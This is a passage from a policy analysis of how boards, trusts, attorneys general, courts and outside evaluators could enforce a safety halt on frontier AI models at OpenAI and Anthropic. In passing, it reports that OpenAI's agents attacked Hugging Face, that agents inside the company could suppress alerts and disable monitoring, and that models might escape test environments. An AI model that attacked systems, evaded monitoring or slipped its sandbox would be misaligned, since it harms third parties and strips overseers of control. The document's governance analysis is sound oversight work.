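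The listing also makes the effect of each decision on Anthropic's market value public. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion, so a 10% fall after a halt would wipe out about $200 billion. Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so they would have less reason to claim they weren't told. They would still be angry, and so might employees who expected to sell. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most existing stockholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year.

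The founders have the most to lose. The prospectus lists each of them with more than 240 million shares, including some options, worth about $27 billion at the opening price. Even if they keep only a fifth after their pledges, each will still have over $5 billion in the company. The trustees have no comparable financial stake, which is the best reason to let them decide whether a model is worth the risk. Under the present rules, however, they can only choose the people who make that decision.

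## Who could enforce or support an override from outside?

Anthropic's trustees can't order a halt themselves, and OpenAI's safety committee can order one but may not want to. An outsider could help by making a passive governing body act, or by protecting one whose action has angered managers, staff and investors. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have the most power to do either.

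### The authority of the attorneys general

A charity's beneficiaries often can't defend their own interests in court, so states give that job to an official. The Delaware Department of Justice says the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a similar role. According to the restructuring memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025), he supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere, and makes sure they keep to their founding documents.

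Attorneys general rarely use this authority to reshape a company. A spokesperson for Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said intervention over a corporate charter "does not happen often" and usually involves nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

The memorandum also requires senior people from OpenAI to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum doesn't require this of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), though Bonta could presumably ask to see its members.

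A quarterly meeting probably won't come at the right time. If a tester finds a danger on a Friday and the launch is the following Thursday, a scheduled meeting has about a 6 in 91 chance, or 7%, of falling in those six days. Bonta can ask for an extra meeting, but only if he knows he needs one.

The 21-day notices don't help much in an emergency either, because they concern changes of control, mission, share rights and headquarters. They might protect a board's powers from being gradually weakened. But three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 then left the nonprofit's board, and the memorandum doesn't require advance notice of departures like theirs. Bonta can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require a notice, so he would have to find and pay for his own experts to assess a dangerous model.

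### If OpenAI breaks its promises

The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both sides have accepted that court's jurisdiction, so OpenAI couldn't delay a case by arguing about where to hold it. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so Bonta would have to ask the judge for an order, such as one making the company comply with a halt. He also reserved all his other rights, which generally include asking a court to protect a charity's assets or, in a serious case, to remove its directors.

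He agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI hadn't left out any material facts. If it had, he could take the more drastic step of claiming that his agreement no longer holds and trying to reopen the whole transaction. But OpenAI's directors know that a judge would be very reluctant to undo it, because investors have since put in $122 billion.

Bonta would have a fairly simple case if the SSC ordered a halt and managers launched the model anyway, because the company would have broken its promise to respect the committee's authority. His case would be much harder if the SSC never ordered a halt. The memorandum lets the committee order one but doesn't specify when it must, so a passive committee wouldn't obviously break any of the terms. Bonta would have to show that the directors had failed in their duty to the mission, and courts give directors wide discretion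 on that question.

California's attorney general also has a reason to hesitate, because stopping a major launch would hurt one of the state's main sources of growth. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI in November 2026, but he did so after the harm had happened and didn't have to block a launch on uncertain evidence.

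### What the states did after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. By the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena.

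According to the same press release, Bonta and other attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress, urging it to regulate large AI models immediately. This suggests they didn't think their existing powers were enough.

California sued OpenAI and the Foundation on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press. He argues that the danger continues, citing in part OpenAI's early October report that agents running inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

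These claims don't depend on OpenAI having a nonprofit, so Bonta could bring a similar suit against Anthropic or Google, neither of which answers to a charity. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press reports a claim that OpenAI broke the memorandum or that the Foundation's directors neglected their duty. But Bonta sued the Foundation as well as the company, which has given the Foundation's directors a reason to worry about how their own conduct will look in court.

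Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) arguably could have required both quickly, before the attack. A court may take years to decide whether to order them.

The state is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. The total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a judge counted each of the 80 known incidents once, but $2.5 billion if the judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them. The order to change OpenAI's practices probably matters more than the fines, unless the judge counts violations very broadly.

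### Who else can sue

The Foundation can sue on its own behalf. It has a contract with OpenAI Group, and it holds far more than the 2% of shares that Delaware law requires for stockholders to enforce a public benefit corporation's duties. But a majority of its board would normally have to approve the lawsuit, so this doesn't help if the board itself fails to act.

A single dissenting director is in a weaker position. Some states let one director of a charity sue over a breach of its purpose, but it isn't clear that a director of OpenAI's nonprofit could do this alone. A federal judge held in August 2026 that Ben & Jerry's independent directors couldn't sue on the company's behalf. A dissenter at OpenAI would probably do better to take her evidence to Bonta or Jennings.

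Members of the public usually can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, since the attorney general represents them. If anyone could sue, a charity might spend much of its money on lawyers. The public can complain to the attorney general, who can ignore the complaint. According to ArcaMax, the campaign group EyesOnOpenAI wrote to the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about the shares that Altman and others held in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier, calling them "evidence of self-dealing". When Elon Musk made Bonta a party to his lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it, partly because the US Constitution limits suits against states in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)).

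Other stockholders can sue if they hold enough shares. At OpenAI they need 2%, which was worth about $17 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, so few besides the Foundation, Microsoft and the largest funds could sue. At Anthropic, which is now a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A wealthy campaigner could buy that many and sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest, though she would have to overcome the courts' usual deference to them. An investor with the same stake who thought the directors had been too cautious could sue for the opposite reason.

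### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He also sued Microsoft. According to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. If he had won, a court might have removed Altman as chief executive, which the nonprofit's board had failed to do in 2023.

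Musk lost because he sued too late, in August 2024. California gives people three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so any harm had to date from after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. A third claim had a cut-off of November 2021. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours' deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had missed the deadlines. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims.

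Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI appealed to that court over the summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

The ruling leaves OpenAI's structure in place. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) notes that the court didn't have to fully examine whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. The court also didn't decide when the nonprofit's directors must overrule the company, or whether they had been too passive. So the case is not evidence either that nonprofit control works or that it is a sham. It does show that a donor who waits too long to sue can lose the chance to have a court answer these questions.

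The trial was still useful because witnesses had to testify under oath. Without it, the public might not know that the SSC had twice formally asked for a delay. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk does own a rival AI company. A rival has the money and motive to pursue a case for years, but it would also gain from a halt at OpenAI whether or not the model was dangerous, so directors could reasonably discount its warnings.

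### Whistleblowers, auditors and evaluators

An outsider can't do much in an emergency without information from inside. SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, makes it safer for employees to provide it. As passed, the law bars large developers from retaliating against employees who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly schedule is too slow when a launch is days away, but an employee can contact the attorney general the same day.

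The law's penalties provide weaker support because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A company that wanted to launch could treat such a fine as a minor expense, although a finding that it broke a safety law might drive away customers. The law also doesn't require a governing body to act on a warning.

Aggressive investigators could discourage safety warnings. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama has subpoenaed the company for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The list would help investigators find witnesses, but an engineer may decide not to write to Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, if doing so could put her name on it.

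Illinois' SB 315 relies on audits. Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety procedures, and a governing body without its own staff could learn a lot from their findings. Auditors are less likely to catch a fault that appears in the week before a launch, unless they are there when it appears.

Outside evaluators embedded in the lab might be able to support an override. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to let outside experts work inside the company, and OpenAI has since announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. If the evaluators found that a model could escape its test environment, they could confirm a warning that managers had dismissed. They might be even more useful after a halt. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, nobody independent could tell the staff whether the directors had good reasons. Employees would find it harder to dismiss a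 test result from METR than the opinion of a few part-time directors. But the evaluators can't order a halt, and managers may be able to restrict what they see or whom they tell.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds little outside support for an override. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Brockman, Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement committing their companies to "robust internal controls". A director could quote it to a manager who resisted a halt. But the commitment is voluntary, and its signers are the sort of executives an override would restrain. President Trump, who hosted them, has resisted calls to slow AI down and signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A board that halted a model shouldn't expect his support, and the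 states may have to defend their own laws against his administration.

### How long outside help takes

A board may have less than a week to stop a launch. The cases so far took much longer, except for the Hershey injunction.

| Outside action | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's attorney general obtains an order blocking the Hershey sale | 12 days from his request |
| California subpoenas OpenAI | About 10 weeks from OpenAI's disclosure |
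| Delaware subpoenas OpenAI | Up to 15 weeks from the disclosure |
| California sues OpenAI | About 17 weeks from the disclosure |
| California reviews OpenAI's restructuring | About 18 months |
| A jury reaches a verdict in *Musk v. Altman* | About 21 months from the lawsuit |

*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) gives the length of the California review. The law can move faster than some of these figures suggest. A judge can issue a temporary order within days if the facts are clear, and Bonta had no launch to block when he was investigating a past attack. But the Hershey trustees had publicly announced that they were considering a sale, whereas an AI company usually keeps its test results to itself, so an attorney general may hear of the danger only after customers have the model.

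Outsiders are more likely to intervene in time if the governing body has already acted. Suppose the SSC halts a model and the managers prepare to release it anyway. Kolter can call Bonta's office, explain the danger and ask for help. As in the Hershey case, a judge would only have to keep things as they were while the two sides argued.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit change directors' votes?

The threat of enforcement could also influence directors before anyone goes to court. A director who expects investigators to read the minutes has a reason to ask about a bad test result, and the trial in Oakland showed that board members may have to explain their decisions under oath. California's suit makes the threat more believable than it was in 2025.

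Take the pessimistic board from the earlier example, which expects a halt to prevent 30 of harm at a cost of 50. Now suppose its members will suffer a penalty L if they stay passive, the danger proves real and somebody sues them successfully. The danger has a one in ten chance of being real, and the suit a one in two chance of succeeding. If a vote to halt protects them even when the order fails, the threat adds

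0.1 × 0.5 × L

to the case for halting. To close the gap of 20, L has to be at least 400, or eight times the cost of the halt.

But courts seldom second-guess directors who were honest and informed. The Delaware rulings on charities and public benefit corporations follow this approach. If the suit has only a one in twenty chance of succeeding, L has to be 4,000. Few directors face anything like that, especially as the company usually pays their legal costs.

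The legal threat therefore probably does more to make directors investigate than to make them halt a launch. A director who ignores a warning is in legal danger, but one who reads the report, consults an expert and votes to launch is fairly safe, even if the vote proves a terrible mistake. Some boards may respond by making the same decisions and keeping better records. Others will order another week of tests because it is an easy way to protect themselves, and those tests may find something that changes their minds.

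If investors sued directors over profits lost by halting a model, the same deference would probably protect the directors. But OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because employees threatened to leave, and no attorney general or judge could have ordered those employees to stay.

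## What would make an override credible?

Courts can uphold a governing body's order, but they can't make engineers stay to carry it out. The governing body and the company have to prepare for resignations themselves before an emergency, as well as for most of the other things that can go wrong between a warning and a lasting halt.

### Start with the weakest step

Suppose that, once the earlier steps have succeeded, five of the six steps of an override each have a 95% chance of success and the other has a 30% chance. The override then works about 23% of the time (0.95^5 × 0.30).

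| Change | Chance that the override works |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Raise the weak step from 30% to 60% | 46% |
| Make the other five steps perfect | 30% |

These figures are illustrative, because there have been too few overrides to measure how often any step succeeds. Whatever the true figures, an override can't succeed more often than its least reliable step.

The steps also affect each other. Suppose obedience is the weak step, and directors become less willing to vote for a halt because they expect staff to ignore it. If the chance of a vote to halt falls from 95% to 50%, the override works only 12% of the time. If better preparation raises obedience to 60% and the directors regain their confidence, the override works 46% of the time, almost four times as often.

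Improving one step can weaken another, though. Suppose voting is the weak step, and a rule that a single break-out blocks a launch raises its chance of success from 30% to 90%. If nothing else changed, the override's chance of working would rise to 70%. But managers might respond by running fewer tests that could find a break-out. If that cut the body's chance of learning about the danger from 95% to 60%, the override would work 44% of the time. The rule is still worth having, but the body also needs some control over the tests.

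Steps can also fail for the same reason. If staff obey the board's order 60% of the time, the order stays in force 60% of the time, and the two are unrelated, both succeed 36% of the time. If both steps fail exactly when staff doubt the danger, both succeed 60% of the time, and a convincing explanation to staff would make both more likely to succeed.

### Direct reports and technical staff

A governing body should receive incident reports at the same time as management, before anyone has summarised them. At OpenAI, this would mean sending the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a report whenever an agent got past a restriction. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, wants companies to disclose more and to let independent auditors check whether the companies do what they claim, according to SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*.

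David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI before he resigned, wants AI companies to have the kind of redundancy that lets an aircraft mechanic tick the wrong box without causing a crash. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he suggests that government could make this an expectation. He was talking about safety generally, but the idea applies well to reporting. If managers fail to pass on one serious incident in five, and an outside evaluator independently misses one in five, both miss only one in 25. But an evaluator who relies on managers' reports will catch almost none of the incidents they leave out.

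The SSC also needs people who can understand the reports. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls on OpenAI to disclose how much money, staff and access to its technology the committee gets, in specific numbers that outsiders can track over time. Five specialists at an assumed $2 million a year each would cost $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation said in March it would spend over the following year.

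A harder problem is that these specialists would decide what busy directors see, much as managers do now. The directors could check on them by reading a few randomly chosen reports themselves each month.

At Anthropic, such reports would naturally go to the board's existing safety and risk committee. Its two members are Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic's trustees would need the reports too, because they may have to decide whether those directors are doing their job.

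### Written triggers

A written trigger replaces part of the judgement with a rule, as stopping boundaries do in clinical trials. At Larkfield AI, an imaginary company, a single break-in could postpone the launch for 14 days, depending on the hospital.

Managers who can choose the number of test runs can weaken the rule without changing its wording. A model that breaks in once in every hundred runs would pass a 40-run test 67% of the time (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67), but a 300-run test only about 5% of the time. Managers can also weaken the rule by deciding what counts as a failure. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The SSC would be safer if its own staff could make those decisions when they disagreed with the advisory group.

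Both companies have proposed triggers for themselves. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic published its original pause rule in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. By the time it listed its shares, it was worth hundreds of times as much and had dropped its promise to pause even if competitors didn't. So the governing body should have to approve any change to a trigger, preferably several months before the change takes effect. The drawback is that a badly chosen trigger will sometimes hold up a safe model, and engineers won't be able to fix the rule in the week they discover the mistake.

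### Independent directors and lawyers

The people who vote on a halt should have no equity in the company, no important business with it and no seat on its board. Anthropic says it intends its trust to consist of "financially disinterested trustees". Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain which directors it considers independent and by what standard.

OpenAI already lets some Foundation directors attend the company's board meetings without being members, which is a reasonable answer to the usual objection that such directors won't know enough about the company. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September, attends as a non-voting observer, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, also has the right to attend. If four of the nine directors who sit on both boards became observers instead, six of the Foundation's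 11 directors, a majority, would serve only the Foundation.

A total ban on customer ties would exclude most experienced executives from the board, because almost any large company may soon be a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be more practical to bar people whose companies depend heavily on the lab, and to make the others sit out votes that affect their companies' contracts.

The directors also need lawyers who don't work for the company, since in a dispute the company's lawyers will probably argue that the order is invalid. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has such lawyers. It also notes that directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. That's an awkward arrangement if the directors need to learn when to act against the company. Keeping a law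 firm on retainer for the nonprofit would cost little compared with almost anything else OpenAI buys.

### Authority over training and internal use

A body that can only block releases could reject every product while the company's most capable model kept building its successor. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's registration statement that using models to build their successors is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though his own forecast is much less certain. If they are right, the most dangerous decisions may concern models that customers never use.

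The body's contract with the company should list training, testing, internal use, release and withdrawal, so that nobody has to argue during an emergency about whether "safety and security" covers a training run. It should also specify whose view prevails while a dispute is unresolved. For example, the company might have to obey an order for the first 14 days, even if it thinks the order exceeds the body's powers, before taking the question to an arbitrator. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the wording of the SSC's approval right and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, which would at least show how far the committee's current powers fall short of these terms.

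Engineers regularly save a model's state during training, so they can usually resume a halted run later. The main cost of a halt is paying for computers that sit idle. Anthropic must pay about $70 billion within a year for computing and other commitments, or roughly $1.3 billion a week. Halting training would waste only part of that, because computers that serve customers could keep running, but a halt of a few weeks could still cost billions.

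A body with the power to override can also slow the company down when nothing is wrong. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who is sceptical of these bodies, says that having to win over a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The company could limit the delay by letting most work proceed unless the body objects.

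### Staff, investors and a successor

A company can reduce how much the people who carry out a halt stand to lose by supporting it, though it can't remove all of the pressure that turned OpenAI's staff against the board in 2023.

The lab could promise in advance that salaries and share grants will continue during a safety halt, and that any postponed share sale will go ahead at no less than the original price. If employees planned to sell $2 billion of shares and the price then fell by 10%, keeping the promise would cost $200 million. Investors could agree in writing, when they invest, that a halt doesn't entitle them to take their money back. Suppliers could agree to keep the servers running whoever is in charge.

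These terms wouldn't stop a rival from offering everyone a job. California generally doesn't let employers bar their staff from joining a competitor, and an agreement between companies not to hire each other's people could break antitrust law. The terms might still help, because many employees in 2023 signed partly from fear that everyone else would leave. An engineer who knows that her colleagues will be paid and can sell their shares later has less reason to expect them to leave.

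Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's first annual report to cover eight topics, none of which concerns what employees would do after an order. This omission is surprising, given how the 2023 dispute ended.

The body should also have successors ready for the chief executive and for whoever controls the servers. Both successors should have seen the kind of evidence that would lead to a halt and agreed to defend a halt if one is ordered. OpenAI's board apparently had nobody prepared in this way in 2023. Many boards already name an emergency successor in case the chief executive falls ill, so the plan needn't look like a plot. But a designated successor might leak the plan or start to want the job.

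Not For Private Gain also proposes that the Foundation appoint its own independent chief executive, who understands safety as well as philanthropy. The Foundation would then have someone working full time on its side of a dispute even before its directors could meet.

### Protection during a dispute

Even if the body succeeds in imposing a halt, its directors can be removed soon afterward. To prevent this, a freeze would start when the body orders the halt and last, say, 90 days. During that time, nobody could remove the directors who voted for the halt, shorten their terms, or amend the contract and charter provisions that give them their power. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no such protection when a new term limit removed three of them during a lawsuit.

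Anthropic built a different safeguard into its trust by letting a supermajority of stockholders overrule it. The trust's designers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the required majority would rise because the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch examined the company's founding legal document and concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from a separate trust agreement, which wasn't public.

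Fried takes the opposite view. He told Gioino in June, before the listing gave the founders their controlling vote, that the investors' "kill switch" made Anthropic's arrangement workable. He expects trustees who know that investors can remove them to back off before they go too far.

Somebody should be able to remove bad trustees. But in a safety emergency the trustees may need to do what investors dislike most, and they would back off if investors could remove them for it. A 90-day freeze on the power to abolish the trust is a fair compromise, because investors or founders could still abolish it afterward, when everyone has seen the evidence. The drawback is that a foolish board could do damage for three months.

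### How OpenAI and Anthropic compare

The ratings below apply to the public record in mid-November 2026.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct incident reports | Partly met: SSC chair gets what the company's board gets | Not publicly known: no published right to raw reports |
| Own technical staff | Unmet: no sign of any oversight staff | Not publicly known: none announced |
| Written triggers | Partly met: thresholds exist, but the 2025 policy lacked safeguards for critical models | Partly met: a pause depends on the company's lead over rivals |
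| Directors without conflicts | Partly met: two of 11 serve only the nonprofit | Partly met: trustees have no stake, but directors make the decision |
| Own lawyers | Not publicly known: OpenAI hasn't said | Not publicly known: nothing published |
| Authority over training and internal use | Partly met: broad wording, unpublished contract | Partly met: only through the directors |
| Terms for staff, investors and suppliers | Not publicly known: none published | Partly met: prospectus warns investors, but no known terms for staff |
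| Succession plan | Not publicly known: none published | Not publicly known: none published |
| Powers protected in a dispute | Partly met: share rights are safer than the SSC's contract | Not publicly known: insiders may be able to overrule the trust |

On this evidence, neither company fully meets any of the nine conditions. Eight of the 18 ratings are "not publicly known", so either company could improve its ratings by publishing documents, if they are favorable. The table also doesn't measure whether directors have the courage to use their powers, and a determined board with four conditions partly met might do better than a timid one with all nine.

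### The case against a strong board

All of these conditions would make it easier for a few unelected people to stop a very large company, and those people could easily be wrong. Suppose a board reviews 200 launches, of which ten are dangerous, and judges 90% of both the dangerous and the safe ones correctly. It stops nine dangerous launches, but it also stops 19 of the 190 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its halts are mistakes.

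Directors who care most about safety may be especially prone to this error. Toner, who does not oppose safety boards, thinks part of the AI safety community underestimates how well society can adapt to dangerous capabilities. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she notes that hundreds of thousands of Americans have the training to make biological weapons, yet there have been few attacks. She attributes this partly to the difficulty of getting the materials.

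A strong board is also worth capturing, and managers, a government or a single rich donor could do it by filling the board with friends over several years. The protections that stop investors from removing a good board in a crisis would then protect the captured one. Fried told Gioino that the current directors of OpenAI's nonprofit probably won't do "anything crazy", but that a structure has to work for decades, including under directors who haven't been chosen yet.

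Gioino's main complaint is that these governing bodies tend to defeat their own purpose, as he thinks OpenAI's old board did in 2023. He adds that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who supplied most of the case against Altman, later founded their own AI companies without a governing body of this kind. They may have had other reasons, such as wanting control for themselves, but few people had seen such a body as closely as they had.

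Fried's evidence is thin because it covers only three companies, one of which is an ice cream maker. OpenAI's board also failed partly because it lacked most of the conditions above. A defender could argue for a better-prepared board, but people can defend nearly any failed design that way.

The objection about competition is harder to answer. Only some AI companies have a governing body, and those companies are probably among the more careful ones. If their boards halt more often, the less careful companies may gain customers and staff. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner described OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as "locked in a race". A better board can do little on its own about a danger that all of them are creating.

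Toner argues more broadly that safety shouldn't depend on finding the right person. In the same November 2026 interview, reported by Infobae, she was asked whether Altman was trustworthy. She replied that we are in pretty bad shape if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and she called for different structures and for more people with more perspectives to take part. She also said she would "of course" vote to dismiss him again. Her argument against relying on a trusted chief executive applies nearly as strongly to relying on Kolter or Christiano.

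### Limits on the board's power

Critics and supporters could agree on a narrower power, giving the body the right to stop or delay a model on safety grounds but not to choose products, set prices or take positions on foreign policy. Ben & Jerry's directors, by contrast, had a social mission vague enough to cover almost any political question. A board that can only stop or delay models is a less attractive target for capture, although a rival would still want to control it.

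Expiry dates would reduce the harm done by mistaken halts. Take the 28 halts in the example above, and suppose that each dangerous launch would do 100 units of harm and each long halt does 50. The nine correct halts prevent 900 units of harm, but all 28 together do 1,400, so the board does more harm than good. Now suppose that every halt lapses after a week unless the board renews it, that a week's halt does 5 units of harm, and that tests in that week show which models are dangerous. The 28 short halts do 140 units of harm and the nine long ones do 450, for a total of 590, well below the 900 prevented. However, tests may not settle the matter in a week, and managers might stall until the halt lapses. The week should therefore include only time when the board has the data and engineers it has asked for.

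The body should also publish its reasons within a few days, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Staff could then judge the decision by those reasons, which OpenAI's employees lacked in 2023, and outsiders could see whether the board was protecting a competitor or a director's investments. Published reasons could also frighten customers and invite lawsuits, so a company will want to keep them short.

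Outside review is the closest of these ideas to what Toner wants. Suppose the governing body and an outside evaluator each object to 60% of dangerous launches and 10% of safe ones, and that their judgements are independent. If either can stop a launch alone, they stop 84% of dangerous launches and 19% of safe ones. If both must agree to stop it, they stop 36% of dangerous launches and 1% of safe ones. A sensible rule might let either of them halt a launch for the first week but require both to agree to a longer halt, provided that the evidence usually becomes much clearer during that week. A court or a state attorney general could decide cases where they still disagree.

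Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen propose making safety committees compulsory at AI start-ups. This would ease the competitive pressure because more companies would bear the same burden. But a committee of an ordinary board would still answer to investors, so the law would also have to specify what its members may consider.

### A drill before the emergency

Companies rehearse fires and power cuts, and they could rehearse an override. Once or twice a year, an outside evaluator such as METR, which already has an agreement with OpenAI, could put a realistic but invented incident into the company's reporting system on a Friday evening. Only a few people would know. The evaluator would then record:

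- how many hours pass before a director of the governing body reads the report
- how long somebody outside management takes to repeat the test
- when the directors vote, and how many of them take part
- whether the company's lawyers and the body's lawyers agree that it has the power to halt
- how quickly engineers stop a real but small training run, and whether it stays stopped for 24 hours
- whether the emergency successor answers the phone and is willing to serve

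The last step of an override, keeping it from being reversed, is the hardest to rehearse. A second team of lawyers could instead spend the day looking for ways to cancel the order or replace the directors, and the body could then close the gaps they found. The exercise would take up a day of computing on one run and perhaps a weekend of the directors' time. The company would publish the times and the vote count, and California's attorney general could ask about them at one of his regular meetings with OpenAI.

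Passing a series of drills would be weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the true chance of failure were 39%, a company would pass six drills in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.61^6 ≈ 0.05. Drills also don't reduce the value of anyone's shares, so they can't show whether staff would accept a long halt to the main product. Failing a drill would be much more informative. If a report takes four days to reach a director when nobody is trying to hide it, the governing body almost certainly couldn't stop a launch planned for the following Thursday.

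The labs could answer some questions without a drill by publishing more about their governance. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement and state exactly which votes would let the founders and employees overrule the trustees. OpenAI could publish the SSC's approval contract and a log of every halt or delay the committee has requested, with the date, the model, the length of the delay and whether management had wanted to go ahead.
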